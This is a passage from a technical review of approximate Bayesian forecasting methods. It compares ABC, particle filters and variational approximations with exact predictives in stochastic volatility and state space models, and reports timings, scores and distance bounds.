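From the first row to the last, ABC simulated about 32 times as many data sets, each ten times as long, so its computation grew about 316-fold. The number of MCMC draws stayed the same, and the computation per draw grew roughly in proportion to $T$. If the trend continued, ABC would lose its advantage at around 15,000 observations. Frazier and colleagues point out that more efficient ABC samplers need far fewer simulations in large samples.

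These are elapsed times on a machine with 12 processor cores. ABC simulations are independent and can run in parallel, but each step of a Markov chain depends on the one before. If ABC used all 12 cores and the chain used one, ABC's advantage in total computing time at $T=500$ was a factor of about 10 rather than 115, and at $T=5{,}000$ ABC used more computing time than the exact method.

### Hidden volatility

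So far a poor posterior for the parameters has done little harm. The results change when the model contains a hidden quantity that moves over time. Frazier and colleagues studied a stochastic volatility model, in which the variance $V_t$ of a financial return is never observed:

$$y_t=\sqrt{V_t}\,\varepsilon_t,\qquad \ln V_t=\theta_1\ln V_{t-1}+\eta_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is standard normal and $\eta_t$ is normal with variance $\theta_2$. To forecast tomorrow's return, one needs the two parameters and also today's variance $V_T$.

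They got the parameters from ABC, keeping 500 of 50,000 draws. The summaries came from an auxiliary model, which is a simpler model that has a likelihood. Here it was GARCH, in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and squared return. They fitted GARCH to the observed data, then matched the slopes of its log likelihood at the fitted parameter values between the observed and simulated data.

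For today's variance they used a particle filter. Given one draw of the parameters, it works as follows:

1. Start with a large number of guesses, called particles, for the first day's variance.
2. Weight each particle by the density it gives to the return observed that day.
3. Draw a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so that good guesses multiply and bad ones die out.
4. Move each particle to the next day with the model's equation for $\ln V_t$ and a fresh random shock.
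5. Repeat from step 2 until the last observation.

After the last weighting, the particles approximate the distribution of $V_T$ given all the returns. Moving them forward one more day gives the variance for the forecast. ABC keeps most of its speed because the filter runs forward only once per parameter draw, and the draws can run in parallel.

With the filter, $G$ almost coincided with $P$, although the posteriors for both parameters clearly differed. Two other auxiliary models, with heavier tails and an asymmetric response to losses, gave nearly the same forecast. When Frazier and colleagues left out the filter and simulated the variance from the model's equation alone, the approximation to $P$ was inaccurate, even with the same ABC draws for the parameters.

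This second error can be large. For example, let $\theta_1=0.95$ and $\theta_2=0.1$, and suppose the market is calm, with $\ln V_T=-1$, about one standard deviation below its mean. A forecaster who knows this gives a return beyond $\pm2$ a probability of 0.3%. One who knows the parameters exactly but ignores the current state gives it about 10%. The TV between their forecasts is 0.21, far more than in any of the earlier examples where only the parameters were uncertain. More data would not help the second forecaster, because the error does not come from the posterior for the parameters. The merging theorem therefore requires that $P$ and $G$ use the same conditional forecast for each $\theta$.

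### A case without an exact predictive

Frazier and colleagues also applied ABC to the S&P 500 index, using a 12-parameter model with random jumps and heavy-tailed shocks to volatility. Exact inference was impractical. They used 1,750 trading days from February 2010 to February 2017, kept the last 250 for testing, and compared four sets of summaries. Each set was based on a different GARCH-type auxiliary model, with some additional statistics, and all four used a particle filter. The scores for the daily return were as follows.

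| Auxiliary model | Log score | CRPS (sign reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| GARCH, normal errors | −1.57 | −1.52 |
| GARCH, Student $t$ errors | −1.28 | −1.05 |
| Threshold GARCH, Student $t$ errors | −1.20 | −0.99 |
| Realized GARCH | −1.95 | −2.10 |

The choice of summaries hardly mattered in the simulations, but here the gaps are large. The CRPS of two forecasts can differ by at most twice the area between their CDFs, so the last two forecasts in the table must have been at least 0.55 apart on average by the area metric. By the triangle inequality, at least one of them was on average 0.28 or more from the missing exact predictive $P$, in the units of the return. For comparison, the shifted forecast in the running example is 0.2 from its $P$.

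Frazier and colleagues recommend the threshold GARCH summaries because they scored best. They reason that under a correct model no approximation should beat the exact predictive on average, but the model may not have been correct. For a second outcome, a measure of the day's volatility, the normal GARCH summaries did best on the log and quadratic scores, and the threshold summaries did best on the CRPS.

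### Approximating the hidden states

The stochastic volatility experiment used ABC for the parameters and a particle filter for the hidden states. Some variational methods approximate both. Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Martin tested how much accuracy is lost by doing so in their study of variational methods for state space models (models with hidden quantities that evolve over time).

The danger is that every observation brings a new hidden state with it. If the approximation loses a little information on each state, the total loss grows as fast as the data, and the posterior for the fixed parameters can settle on the wrong values. Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Martin show that a variational estimate is consistent if the loss per observation, which they call the scaled Jensen's gap, goes to zero. In a simple example, the observation is $\alpha$ times a hidden state plus noise, and the approximating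 family for the states ignores the observations. The fit is then best when the states have no effect, so the variational posterior piles up at $\alpha=0$ whatever the true $\alpha$ is. (They add that the persistence of the states goes to the bottom of its allowed range. With $\alpha=0$, however, the observations contain no information about persistence, and the fit per observation is equally good for every value.)

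Their simulations used a series with a hidden mean and a hidden log variance. In one version only the mean was persistent, in another only the variance, and in the third both. They compared MCMC with two variational methods. The method of Loaiza-Maya and co-workers approximates only the posterior for the parameters and draws the states from their exact conditional distribution. The method of Quiroz and co-workers approximates the states as well.

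With 11,000 observations, when only the variance was persistent, the root mean squared error in the estimated hidden mean was 0.021 for MCMC, 0.025 with exact states and 0.265 with approximate states. These errors are relative to the estimate one would get by knowing the true parameters. The method with approximate states was also the slowest, taking about 130 seconds, roughly twice as long as either of the others.

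They then made one-step forecasts, beginning with 1,000 observations and adding one at a time. The table gives average log scores over the first 100, the first 1,000 and all 10,000 forecasts.

| Persistent part | Forecasts | MCMC | Variational, exact states | Variational, approximate states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | −1.129 | −1.144 | −1.151 |
| Variance | 1,000 | −1.268 | −1.273 | −1.274 |
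| Variance | 10,000 | −1.193 | −1.194 | −1.212 |
| Mean and variance | 100 | −1.185 | −1.188 | −1.218 |
| Mean and variance | 1,000 | −1.334 | −1.338 | −1.345 |
| Mean and variance | 10,000 | −1.268 | −1.271 | −1.301 |

When only the mean was persistent, the three methods were within 0.002 of one another over 10,000 forecasts.

The table only partly supports the conclusion of Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Martin that the differences become meaningful over long evaluation periods. In the hardest model, the gap between MCMC and the method with approximate states did not grow steadily; it was 0.033 over 100 forecasts, 0.011 over 1,000 and 0.033 again over 10,000. It did become easier to detect, since a gap of 0.033 is little more than one standard error after 100 forecasts but more than ten after 10,000. The gap also did not shrink as the estimation sample grew from 1,000 to 11,000 observations,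 which is what one would expect if the method with approximate states is inconsistent.

The study compares scores and doesn't calculate TV or the Hellinger distance, but both can be bounded. In the hardest model, MCMC scored the same as the true distribution to three decimals over 10,000 forecasts. The gap of 0.033 is therefore close to the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P$ to $G$, and by Pinsker's inequality, the average TV is at most about 0.13.

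The size of the loss also depends on the score. In the same comparison, approximating the states raised the CRPS penalty by about 1%, from 0.491 to 0.497. It raised the penalty under the interval score, which depends on the width and coverage of a 95% prediction interval, by over 6%, from 4.42 to 4.71. Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Martin attribute the poor result to posteriors with overly thin tails, which make the predictive's tails too thin. A researcher who looked only at $D$, the expected extra penalty under the CRPS, could easily have judged the approximation harmless.

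### Posteriors that never agree

*Variational predictive resampling* (Battaglia, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) confirms that a permanent gap between the approximate and exact posteriors need not carry over to the forecast when there are no hidden states to approximate. It studies observations from a multivariate normal distribution with unknown means and known correlations. The variational posterior treats the means as independent. It has the right centre, but its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior converges to a positive number instead of zero.

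For two variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, that number is 0.83. The predictives still merge because both posteriors narrow around the same centre. With 100 observations, ignoring the prior, the divergence between the predictives is about 0.00004 and their total variation distance is about 0.003.

Battaglia and colleagues use the accurate variational predictive to correct the inaccurate variational posterior. They simulate a future observation from the predictive, add it to the data, refit the approximation and repeat many times. The parameter estimate from the completed data set counts as one draw from the corrected posterior. In the normal example, the divergence of the corrected posterior from the exact one goes to zero like $1/n^2$. In a logistic regression with strongly correlated coefficients, the method recovered most of the dependence that the original approximation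 had missed.

The same insensitivity makes it hard to tune an approximation by its forecasts. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) tried to choose the power of a tempered posterior by leave-one-out cross-validation on 1,000 simulated data sets. In small samples, the procedure mostly picked either a power of zero, which ignores the data, or an infinite power, which ignores the prior. A wide range of powers also gave about equally good forecasts in a deliberately misspecified regression. They leave open which models with layers of hidden quantities behave this way, and the variational results above suggest caution with such models.

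When the model is misspecified, matching $P$ may not be the aim. In the simulations of *ABC-based Forecasting in State Space Models*, the predictive built for a given score performed best on that score, and both methods tested were typically more accurate than the exact predictive from the misspecified model. *Learning the distance for ABC and localized neural posterior estimation* (2026) also focuses on misspecified state space models and notes that one can choose the summaries by their predictive loss.
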